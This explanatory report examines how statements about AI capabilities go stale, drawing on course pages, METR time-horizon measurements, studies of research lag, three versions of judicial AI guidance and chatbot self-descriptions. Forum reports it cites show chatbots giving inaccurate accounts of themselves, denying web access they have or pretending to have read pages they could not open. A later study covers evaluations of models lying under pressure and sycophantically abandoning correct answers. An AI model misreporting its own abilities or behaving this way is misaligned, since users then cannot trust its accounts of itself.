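# How statements about AI capabilities go out of date while users keep their old beliefs

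## What a capability statement is and how it goes out of date

People learn what an AI system can do largely from other people's accounts of it, such as the developer's documentation, training courses, research papers and press reports. Developers change their systems every few weeks, but the accounts often stay the same. *Finding Sources Basics*, a University of British Columbia course page, states that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has no access to the internet and draws only on information from 2021 and before. The words "At the time of writing this page" appear above this advice, but the page has no date, and the university still had it online in October 2025.

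The advice was true when ChatGPT was new. OpenAI then gave paying subscribers a browsing feature in June 2023, but switched it off on 3 July because, as the trade site CMSWire reported, it could reproduce the full text of a web page on request. Browsing came back that autumn, again only for paying customers. OpenAI announced this on LinkedIn and X but not in a blog post, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI released a better search function to paying users on 31 October 2024, then extended it to everyone with an account on 16 December 2024 and to people without accounts on 5 February 2025 (*Introducing ChatGPT search*, 2024). From that last date, at the latest, the advice was false for anyone who could open ChatGPT.

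A regular user would probably notice that the statement is out of date, since answers now include links to web pages. The belief could more easily survive in a student who takes the course before trying the tool, or in a lecturer who read the page once and based assignment rules on it.

The UBC sentence is a "capability statement" (or "capability disclosure"), a claim about what an AI system can or cannot do, made by its developer, a trainer, a researcher or the system itself. It is also "stale", meaning that it was true or reasonable when it was made but is false or misleading about the system a person uses now. Capability statements shape a user's "mental model", the working picture of what a system does well, where it fails and when to trust it. An outdated mental model is likely to lead to "miscalibrated trust", meaning that the user trusts the system more or less than its current reliability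 on the task warrants.

Sometimes a developer changes the model behind a product without telling users, who then have no chance to correct their beliefs about it. This is called a "silent update". The return of browsing in 2023 was not strictly a silent update, because OpenAI announced it and the change was to a tool, not the model. But the announcement did not inform subscribers who followed neither of the social media accounts that carried it.

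### How a true statement becomes false

A capability statement can go out of date because the developer replaces the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* list three new models for Enterprise customers from 29 September to 26 October 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6 was released under the access setting that administrators had chosen for an earlier model, GPT-6 Sol, so companies that allowed GPT-6 Sol also received GPT-6 without making another decision. A memo from early September about the errors ChatGPT makes in a company's spreadsheets may now describe a model that nobody there uses.

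Tools and product features, such as web search, can change while the model stays the same. For example, OpenAI opened the add-in for Microsoft Word to Enterprise and university customers on 17 September 2026. Such changes can also remove abilities. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI stopped members of the affected Enterprise workspaces from creating new "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. A course from the previous summer that teaches staff to build one has been wrong for those members since that day. General warnings that the technology moves fast help little here. In a guide that was online in June 2025, Reed College Library warned that AI tools' web capabilities are "constantly (and quickly!) evolving" and wrote in the next sentence that ChatGPT generally gives only text and does not reliably link to the internet, without indicating which part was out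 of date.

A statement can also be accurate about one version but wrong about the one its reader uses. In 2024 the University of Illinois Library gave September 2021 as the "knowledge cutoff" of the free ChatGPT, i.e. the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. The library specified the free version, but a student with a paid account could easily miss that. The University of Sheffield Library's *Critical Generative AI literacy* still gave the same date for the free version in March 2025, a month after OpenAI had opened search to everyone, so the cutoff no longer limited what free users could find out. Models can also differ between products on the same plan. GPT-6.1 Terra is available in two OpenAI products, Work and Codex, but not in the ordinary chat window, so two colleagues on the same plan can disagree about what "ChatGPT" does and both be right.

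Finally, a capability statement depends on the model's settings. Enterprise users choose how long the model works through a problem, or "reasons", before it answers, on a scale from Instant to Extra High. A failure at Instant is weak evidence about how the model performs at Extra High. Set-up also affects professional tests. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its staff first choose and adjust the software that gives a model its tools, and later check whether the model had a large enough budget of text to work with. The score depends on both the model and this set-up, so a user with fewer tools or a smaller budget may well get worse results.

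### When a stale belief changes what a user does

An outdated statement can understate or overstate what an AI system can do. Saying that a system can't do something it can leads to "underuse", where people avoid a system that would have helped them. This error may come from an old course page, a paper that tested a model the developer has since replaced, or a chatbot that wrongly says it lacks a tool. Overstating what a system can do leads to "overreliance", where people accept output that they should have checked.

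A false "can" is also easier to discover than a false "cannot". Somebody who believes that ChatGPT cannot search the web has no reason to ask it for this week's news, and so never learns that it can. Users do try abilities they think a system has. If the ability is gone, as with custom GPTs, the user finds out within a minute and loses little. The harm comes when the system still produces an answer, but a less reliable one than the user expects.

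Whether any of this matters for a given decision depends on the stakes, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose that accepting a correct answer gains the user b and accepting a wrong one costs c, both measured against what the user would otherwise do, such as working the answer out by hand. If the answer is correct with probability p, accepting it is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. That is greater than zero exactly when

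p > c/(b + c).

The right-hand side is the "reliance threshold". If a correct answer saves one hour and a wrong one wastes three, then b = 1, c = 3 and the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. The user should accept answers from a system that is right 80% of the time and decline those from a system that is right 70% of the time.

A user acts on the reliability they believe in, and the consequences follow from the true one. The choice therefore changes only if the two lie on opposite sides of the threshold. With b = 1 and c = 3:

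| Believed reliability | True reliability | User's choice | Better choice | Average loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | decline | decline | none |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | decline | accept | 0.6 hours (underuse) |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | accept | accept | none |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | accept | decline | 0.6 hours (overreliance) |

The loss in the second and fourth rows equals (b + c) times the distance between the true reliability and the threshold, here 4 × 0.15. It does not depend on how wrong the belief was. If the true reliability is 0.90, a user who believes it is 0.74 loses as much per answer as one who believes it is 0.10. If the true reliability is 0.70, a user who believes it is 0.20 loses nothing.

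The same outdated page can therefore mislead one reader and not another. Suppose an update raises a system's reliability from 0.6 to 0.8 and the page still gives the old figure. Someone drafting a birthday invitation, with b and c both equal to 1, has a threshold of 0.5 and is right to accept the output at either figure. A pharmacist checking a dose, with c nine times b, has a threshold of 0.9 and is right to decline it at either figure. The page misleads only readers whose thresholds fall between the two figures. A reader with a threshold of 0.75, for example, would decline the output when they should now accept it. This calculation assumes that users know roughly how much harm an error would do, which is optimistic.

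### How fast a statement ages

The best-known measure of the pace of change is METR's "time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each AI system attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the system can manage, not how long the system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than the humans on tasks they complete.

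In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. Over m months it therefore grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6), which is 1.8 after three months, 3.2 after six and about 10 after twelve. A statement that was exact a year ago thus understates the present horizon roughly tenfold. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and counting back at the same rate gives 2.7 hours for the year before. A manager who goes by the older figure would expect even odds of success on an afternoon's programming, when the current models have even odds on more than three working days of it.

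The estimated doubling rate has also gone out of date more than once. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months, possibly shortening to four. At seven months, a year-old statement is off by a factor of 3.3. METR's next set of tasks gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, as quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, a year-old statement is off by a factor of 6.9.

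Specialists have trouble keeping up too. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. Within seven weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is closer to her first forecast, but the task sets differ, so this does not settle which forecast was better. The estimate that changed her mind was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

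The tenfold figure seems more reliable than the horizon lengths in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same 10% margin applies to the 3.6-month doubling time, the one-year factor lies between about 8 and 13. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

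A horizon ten times as long does not mean ten times the ability, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon also doesn't give the p that a user needs for a particular job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and varied on the rest.

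There are also good reasons not to apply the figure to other kinds of work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, but the starting levels were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Recent results are weaker on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

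The writer Ramez Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that charts built on METR's are badly misleading about real work. He compared them with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizons derived from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of those ratios depends on how he converts scores on a different capability index into METR horizons, and critics have disputed that conversion. The direction of the gap fits METR's own finding that AI systems do worse on messier tasks. A manager who hears "tenfold in a year" and applies it to all office work would go from wrongly believing that AI can't do a task to wrongly believing that it can.

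## Research papers and official guidance that describe older models

METR gives the same tasks to each new model, so its results can keep up with the technology. But in most AI research, a team tests one or a few models and publishes a paper that describes only those models, however long people keep reading it. Doctors, teachers and officials who can't test a system themselves depend on such papers or on their institutions' guidance, which also goes out of date.

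### How far behind the tested models are

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. From 112,303 candidates, it kept 18,574, each of which tested at least one named model on an applied task, such as answering medical questions or writing code, and reported a numerical result. It then compared the best model in each paper with the frontier model, the most capable model available to the public when the tests took place.

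Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the models tested in papers were from the frontier using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and its later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points. Across the 12,668 papers the two researchers could score, the median gap to the frontier was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times that difference. Roughly one paper in six tested the frontier model itself.

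The main caveat is that only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. The median gap is 14.84 points if testing took place on the day of publication and 3.83 if it took place a year earlier. Among the 746 papers that state their test date and have a scored model, the median gap is 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. These papers may not be typical. Test dates appear in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of programming papers, and researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully. The literature does trail the frontier, but the size of the gap at the time of testing is uncertain by a factor of about three.

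The frontier at the time of reading matters more to a reader than the frontier at the time of testing. The 14.84-point figure is roughly the gap at publication, and that gap grows with every later release.

The gap at testing is also widening, by about 4 points a year according to Gringras and Salahshoor, while the frontier rises by about 12.5. The models in the literature are therefore improving at roughly two-thirds of the frontier's pace. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reached a similar result by measuring time instead of capability. In 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, the newest model a paper mentioned was on average about four months old at publication in early 2023 and eighteen months old in spring 2026. Medical researchers switched to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the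 ageing that would have occurred if they had kept using the same mix of models.

Some of the error in *Frontier Lag* comes from how Gringras and Salahshoor extracted details from many papers. They used a language model and had two people check a sample. The two people agreed less often than planned on which model was a paper's main one. The study's registered rules called for a halt at that point, but the study continued. The effect seems limited, since the median gap was 10.45 points using the most favourable model in each paper and 14.01 using the least favourable. Many papers also name only "ChatGPT", which the study counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. Assigning a model by date instead lowers the median gap to 9.01 points.

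Readers can allow for a model's age if they know which model a paper tested, but an estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of an abstract doing so have risen by about 23% a year. A doctor who reads that language models fail at diagnosis cannot tell that the researchers used, for example, a small model without web search. The full text often omits such details too. Only 21.2% of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning setting reported whether it was on.

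### Why faster peer review would help only partly

Slow publication is probably one reason research papers describe older models. The physician Vinay Prasad called a medical paper from June 2026 "already obsolete" because its most recent tests dated from February. He blamed editors, reviewers and publishers for much of the delay.

In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with one another or with some other standard. For each publication, Gabashvili measured the time since the release of the newest model tested, separating the time before submission to the journal from the time after it. The median time from model release to publication was 474 days, or 15.6 months.

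| Year | Publications | Median model age | Appeared after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 732 | 531 days | 97.0% |

The last column covers only publications whose model had an identifiable successor, such as a later version from the same developer. Its values kept rising in 2026 although the median age fell slightly. A tenth of publications tested models more than 996 days old in 2025, and more than 1,295 days old in 2026.

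The early part of the trend warrants some caution because a chatbot released in late 2022 could not be two years old in a 2023 paper. Gabashvili also took nearly all the papers from 2023 and 2024 from existing reviews, and nearly all those from 2026 from new searches.

The overall age of the models agrees with other work on medicine. In the *Journal of Endourology*, Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026) examined 5,343 medical papers that named a specific generative AI model. Gabashvili reports that they found a median model age of 14.2 months and that newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. The health papers in Gabashvili's own sample have the same median.

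Most of a model's ageing happens before the paper about it is submitted to a journal. Gabashvili found usable submission dates for 494 journal articles that were published after the release of a successor to the model they described. For 398 of them (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. The median model was 299 days old at submission, and the median time from submission to publication was 137 days.

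Of the 538 articles with usable dates and a known successor to the model they describe, 92% appeared after the successor's release. If journals had published every manuscript on the day it arrived, that share would have been 74%. Peer review may contribute somewhat more to the delay than this suggests, because the submission date comes from the journal that finally accepted the paper. Months lost to rejections elsewhere therefore count as time before submission, and the dates can't separate them from time spent getting approval, collecting data or writing.

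Posting a preprint, a version that authors release without peer review, avoids the journal's delay. Preprints also tend to cover newer models to begin with, and the median age of those models was 218 days at posting. After adjusting for year and source, Gabashvili estimated that the models in preprints were 109 days newer than those in manuscripts newly submitted to journals. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a fuller analysis, and the two groups contain different studies, so it is unclear how much authors would gain by switching to preprints.

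Randomised trials, the most rigorous medical studies, have an even longer lag. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. In 62% of the trials, the model belonged to a family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. The researchers conclude that the lag comes from the choice of model, not from the time careful research takes.

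This goes further than the evidence allows. The comparison covers only 22 trials. The measure also appears to date a study's model by a recent release in the same family. If so, a trial that used the first GPT-4 would look up to date for as long as OpenAI kept releasing models under that name. Their practical advice is still sensible. Researchers could choose the newest model when they register a trial, or design the trial so that they can replace the model partway through.

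### Whether an old result still holds

The age of a test does not settle whether its result is still true, although Prasad's use of "obsolete" implies that it does. Gringras and Salahshoor reject this inference, writing, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A new model may fail at the same task for the same reason, and a finding about how doctors use a chatbot's advice may still hold after the chatbot is replaced.

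In addition, many people do not use the frontier model. A hospital that uses a small, cheap model may learn more from a paper about that model than from one about the newest. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis with the frontier limited to affordable models, but lacked the historical prices. The gap they measured therefore overstates how outdated the literature is for users of cheaper systems.

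Gringras and Salahshoor did not find that papers with negative conclusions were further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20. One would expect a gap if old models explained most of the failures in the literature. Its absence does not show that the failures persist in new models, because whether authors call a result good or bad also depends on the difficulty of the task and on what they expected.

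Researchers could check whether a particular paper's conclusion still holds by giving the same questions, with the same prompts and scoring, to a model that people use now. If the developer still offers the old model, they would test that too, to confirm that they can reproduce the original score. A large rise in the score would show that the conclusion is out of date, while a similar score would show that it still holds. They would also need some new questions of the same kind, because the new model may have been trained on the published ones. In an audit of ChatGPT studies cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, Balloccu and colleagues counted about 4.7 million benchmark items that researchers had exposed to the models within a year.

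*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026) compares models of different ages on the same clinical questions and prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all scored over 90%, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B did worse. A warning based on GPT-3.5 would have been out of date for users of GPT-4o, but a result from GPT-4o would have held for GPT-5. The researchers attribute the higher scores to training text that included a newer medical guideline. That is plausible, but the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways, and the comparison cannot isolate the guideline's effect.

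In programming, scores kept rising from one model to the next. Gringras and Salahshoor assembled public results that imply scores of about 34% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems for a model to fix. They offer the comparison only as an illustration, because the software and settings around the models also changed. If the scores carried over to a programmer's own work, someone with a reliance threshold of 75% would have reason to accept output from only the last of these three models.

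### What authors would need to report

Nobody can repeat a test without knowing what the original researchers tested. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, with 13 items in four groups:

- **The model:** its exact version, the provider and means of access, and the dates of testing.
- **The comparison:** why the authors chose this tier of model, whether they claim to describe the frontier or something more limited, and what they compared the model with.
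- **The set-up:** whether reasoning was on and at what level, which tools the model had, what software surrounded it, and how the authors wrote their prompts.
- **The analysis:** the sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

They set three of these items as a minimum: the exact version, the scope of the claim and, where it applies, the reasoning setting. Journals would reject a paper without review if it lacked any of the three. Supplying them would take about two sentences in the methods section.

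This minimum leaves out the details that authors most often omit. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these, 96.9% gave the model version, but only 50.9% said when the researchers queried the model, and 6.3% reported whether the model could use the web. The date is especially important when researchers test a product like ChatGPT through its website, because the developer can change the model or its tools without changing the product's name. A separate specification of VERSIO-AI requires both the date and the version, but drops the other two requirements. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two rules.

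VERSIO-AI is a proposed checklist, and there is no evidence yet on whether it would improve the literature. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028. The checklist applies only to authors, whereas the law governs what developers must document. The checklist can't keep a paper current, but it would let readers work out how old the evidence is.

### Three versions of a guide for judges

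Official guidance, unlike a published paper, can be revised. For example, three dated versions of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023) are public. The judiciary of England and Wales issued the first on 12 December 2023, replaced it on 14 April 2025, and then replaced that version with one dated 8 October 2025.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
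|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot | Bard | Bard | Gemini |
| Microsoft's Bing Chat | named | named | removed |
| Where answers come from | prompts and training data | same | same |
| Legal analysis by chatbots | not convincing | same | same |
| Bias in legal knowledge | towards US law | same | towards US and historic law |
| Paid subscriptions | use one if you have it | same | removed |
| Tools to treat as public | all AI tools | all public AI tools | all public AI tools |
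| Suitable office tasks | emails, memoranda | also summarising meetings | same |

The product names went out of date first. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, but the April 2025 version still had instructions for switching off the chat history in "Google Bard". The correction came twenty months after the renaming. Microsoft had begun to call Bing Chat "Copilot" in November 2023, shortly before the first version appeared. In April 2025 the judiciary introduced judges to Copilot Chat, a secure Microsoft tool, but still used the name Bing Chat in the same document. These errors probably did little harm, since a judge who looks for Bard will soon find Gemini.

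The description of how chatbots work is a more serious case. All three versions say that public chatbots generate text from the user's prompts and from training data, not from authoritative databases. OpenAI had opened web search to everyone about ten weeks before the second version came out. ChatGPT could then look up a recent case and link to it, but a judge who relied on this explanation would not have expected that. The warning about authoritative databases is less outdated, because a web search can return a poor source as easily as a good one.

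The broadest claim is the same in every version. Legal analysis is on the list of tasks not recommended because "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Local Government Lawyer (2023) put this claim in a headline the week the first version came out, and publications rarely revise old headlines. The word "current" makes the sentence look up to date each time the judiciary reissues it, although it refers to different systems. At the average rate that Gringras and Salahshoor give for the frontier, the best models gained about 23 points on Epoch's index between the first version and the third, nearly three times the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. No version cites a test of legal reasoning, so readers can't tell whether the judiciary checked the claim again. The claim is probably false as a general statement about the best chatbots of late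 2026.

All three versions also say that public chatbots "remember every question that you ask them" and can use the information to answer other people, a claim that was doubtful from the start. The next paragraph advises judges to switch off the chat history, which the later versions say "should prevent" the use of their data for training. The claim is too sweeping, but it errs on the safe side, because a judge who believes it will keep confidential material out of a public chatbot, as the guide asks.

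The judiciary handled one change well by stating in advance what would make its advice out of date. In 2023 it told judges to assume that any AI tool could make public whatever they typed into it, until tools designed for the courts became available. When Copilot Chat arrived, the judiciary limited the rule to public tools.

The guide also lists signs that someone may have used AI to write a submission, including American spelling and unfamiliar citations. These are capability statements too, since they imply that a chatbot won't write like an English lawyer. A litigant can ask for British spelling, and better models make fewer obvious mistakes. A judge who relies on the list may therefore be reassured when these signs are absent. The October 2025 version added two more signs, a leftover prompt and a leftover chatbot refusal, which also appear only when the user is careless.

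The warnings that lasted are mostly instructions to judges to check information before relying on it, keep private material out of public chatbots and take personal responsibility for anything produced in their name. Even when a tool is 95% accurate, checking is worthwhile if an error could decide somebody's case. Statements that AI tools "may" invent cases or get the law wrong are also still true, but they don't specify how often this happens, so they are of little use to a judge deciding when to trust an answer.

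A judge who had read the first version would have struggled to spot what changed. The April 2025 introduction mentions the arrival of Copilot Chat, but neither revision marks its other changes. The UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) cites the quick replacement of the April version as a sign of how fast AI is developing. Yet several of the edits corrected things that had been wrong for more than a year, and the claim about legal analysis did not change.

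The judiciary's public tone has since become more favourable. Rose (2026) reported in October, in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, that the incoming Master of the Rolls, one of the country's most senior judges, sees "potentially transformative implications for justice". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's general policy, *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, was also online that month and covers safeguards and how the judiciary keeps its approach under review. According to Scottish Legal News, it allows AI to support court work but not to replace judges' decisions. Such a rule can stay in force however good the models become, because it concerns who should decide a case rather than what a chatbot can do.

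### How common outdated guidance is

The judges' guide was revised twice in under two years, but other institutions may not revise theirs as often. The Courts of New Zealand's *Guidelines for use of generative artificial intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* (2023) also date from December 2023, and the web page they appear on lists Bing Chat and Google Bard as examples. The university pages from British Columbia, Illinois, Sheffield and Reed College show the same problem in libraries and courses.

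These cases were chosen because something in them was out of date, so they can't be used to estimate how many guides are out of date. Few studies appear to measure this for university, library or workplace guidance. Researchers would have to collect archived copies, pick out each capability statement and compare it with the developers' release notes. Counting the institutions that have an AI policy would not be enough, and neither would checking the date on the page, since the judiciary reissued old claims under new dates. Until someone does a large study of this kind, the rate at which guidance goes out of date and the usual delay before a correction will remain unknown.

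## What chatbots say about their own abilities

A user who distrusts an old guide can ask the chatbot what it can do. The reply is a "self-description", meaning anything a model says about its own version, tools, abilities or likely behaviour. Models base these answers partly on material that is months or years old, and the answers can overstate or understate what a model can do. They still look more trustworthy than a course page because the chatbot has just produced them.

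Users of OpenAI's developer forum have reported that ChatGPT wrongly denies having certain abilities. In the thread *ChatGPT internet access issues*, a GPT-4o user says that ChatGPT sometimes searched the web and sometimes said it couldn't, and once said it could never get online in real time. After the user complained to it, it ran several searches in a row. In another thread, *ChatGPT is unaware of the way Browsing is implemented*, a user reports that ChatGPT confirmed it had a browser but said the tool could reach only "a static snapshot of the internet". Some of these denials may have been true at the time, since tools sometimes fail. But OpenAI's help page *How to Ask ChatGPT About Its Features* gives "I don't currently have access to memory" as an example of something ChatGPT may say without having checked.

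The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, described the opposite error, in which a chatbot claims an ability it lacks. In March 2023, people were pasting web addresses into ChatGPT and asking for summaries, and it responded as if it had read the pages, although it could not open them. Willison's article itself went out of date when OpenAI first gave browsing to paying customers. More than a year later, in August 2024, he changed "can't" to "couldn't" in the title and added a correction.

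### Where the answers come from

A chatbot's oldest source of information about itself is its training text, which ends before the model's release and so can't describe the finished model or any tool that the developer adds later. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, but its reliable knowledge ends more than eight months earlier, in January 2025, according to Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026), a Russian-language page that reproduces the model's instructions in English. Training text does contain a great deal about earlier chatbots, including advice like the University of British Columbia's, and it stays the same while the developer offers the model.

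Developers can also "fine-tune" a model by training it further on selected examples, which can include facts about the model itself, such as its name and maker. These facts may be newer than the rest of the training text, but they too are fixed once training ends. A developer who adds web search a month later has to train the model again or provide the new information in some other way.

Developers usually give a chatbot newer information through the "system prompt", text that they place before every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that this text gives Claude up-to-date information, such as the company's current models and products. Anthropic can edit it without retraining the model. Claude Opus 5, for example, has a knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to two other models to comply with US export controls, and on 1 July it restored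 access. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian-language page for that model, includes a short account of these events. The prompt states that Claude knows about them only from this notice, and instructs it not to deny the suspension.

The software around the model also gives it a list describing the tools available in the current chat. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, asked Opus 4.7 to copy out its list and received 23 names, including tools for searching the web, checking the weather and finding past conversations. This list is probably the best source for questions about tools, since the model needs it to use them. It can be incomplete, because Anthropic holds some tools back until the model searches for them.

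A chatbot's description of itself can go out of date even within one conversation. Claude users can switch models partway through, so the Opus 5 prompt includes a note that earlier messages giving another model's name or cutoff "may still be accurate".

Outsiders can't always tell which source an answer came from. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations after the published prompt had stopped mentioning the tool. The model gave detailed rules for using it and attributed them to extra instructions that depend on which features are on. Anthropic does not publish those instructions, so Willison could not check the answer against them.

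A model with web access can look up documents about itself. Its answer is then as current as the page it finds, which could be the developer's latest release notes or a library guide from 2023.

A chatbot's training data can contradict its list of available tools. In the forum thread *ChatGPT Plus not accessing the internet*, a user attributes a confused answer to the model's knowledge ending in April 2023, before ChatGPT had browsing. Willison (2025), in *claude_code_docs_map.md*, likewise finds it unsurprising that AI tools answer questions about themselves badly, since their training data is older than the tools. On this account, false denials occur when the model follows its old training data instead of its tool list. This explanation is plausible, but neither the user nor Willison tested it.

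### Whether a model describes itself or AI in general

A user may also want to know how a model would behave or how well it would do, which a list of its tools doesn't show. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models draw on any knowledge of themselves when they answer such questions. They used nine behavioural evaluations, on topics including factual knowledge, demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, from six developers in total. Each frontier model was tested with reasoning off and again at a low setting, making twelve entries in all.

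Each evaluation has several conditions, and Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model behaves in a certain way in each. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The model then predicted its own rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means they are useless for telling one condition from another. The table gives the averages.

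| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Answers from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model's measured record in other conditions | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The controls in the other columns undermine what the first column suggests, which is that models have a little self-knowledge when given enough detail. When Blandfort and Pawar replaced "you" with "capable AI agents in general" but otherwise kept the questions the same, the predictions were no worse. The difference was −0.03 in favour of the general question (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03).

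The top and bottom rows of the last column use the average of what other models predicted about themselves. These averages matched the target model's behaviour better than its own predictions did. That comparison is slightly unfair because averaging reduces random error, so Blandfort and Pawar also compared the models one by one. Each model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models, so almost nothing in them was specific to the model giving them. In the middle row, an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the same record as the target model and predicted the target's behaviour more accurately.

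In a further control that used only measured behaviour, the average of the other models correlated with the target model's behaviour at +0.53, more than twice the correlation for the target's own best answers. Blandfort and Pawar also estimated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the random error in each measurement, and excluded cases where this was too low. Noisy measurements therefore can't explain the weak results.

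Asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general changed their answers in one respect. When they had only a description, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Frontier models were not measurably better than the smaller models at describing themselves from a description. The difference was +0.02, with a confidence interval of −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

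These results say less about abilities than about behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in an evaluation is specific to one model as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement error allows. The share is about 0.97 on evaluations of whether a model follows a company's policy while using tools. On the capability evaluation, which uses questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, it is only about 0.04. The other models' average then reaches 98% of the possible correlation, since the square root of 0.96 is 0.98. Models find the same subjects hard, so a model that knew itself perfectly could hardly do better than one that knew only about AI in general.

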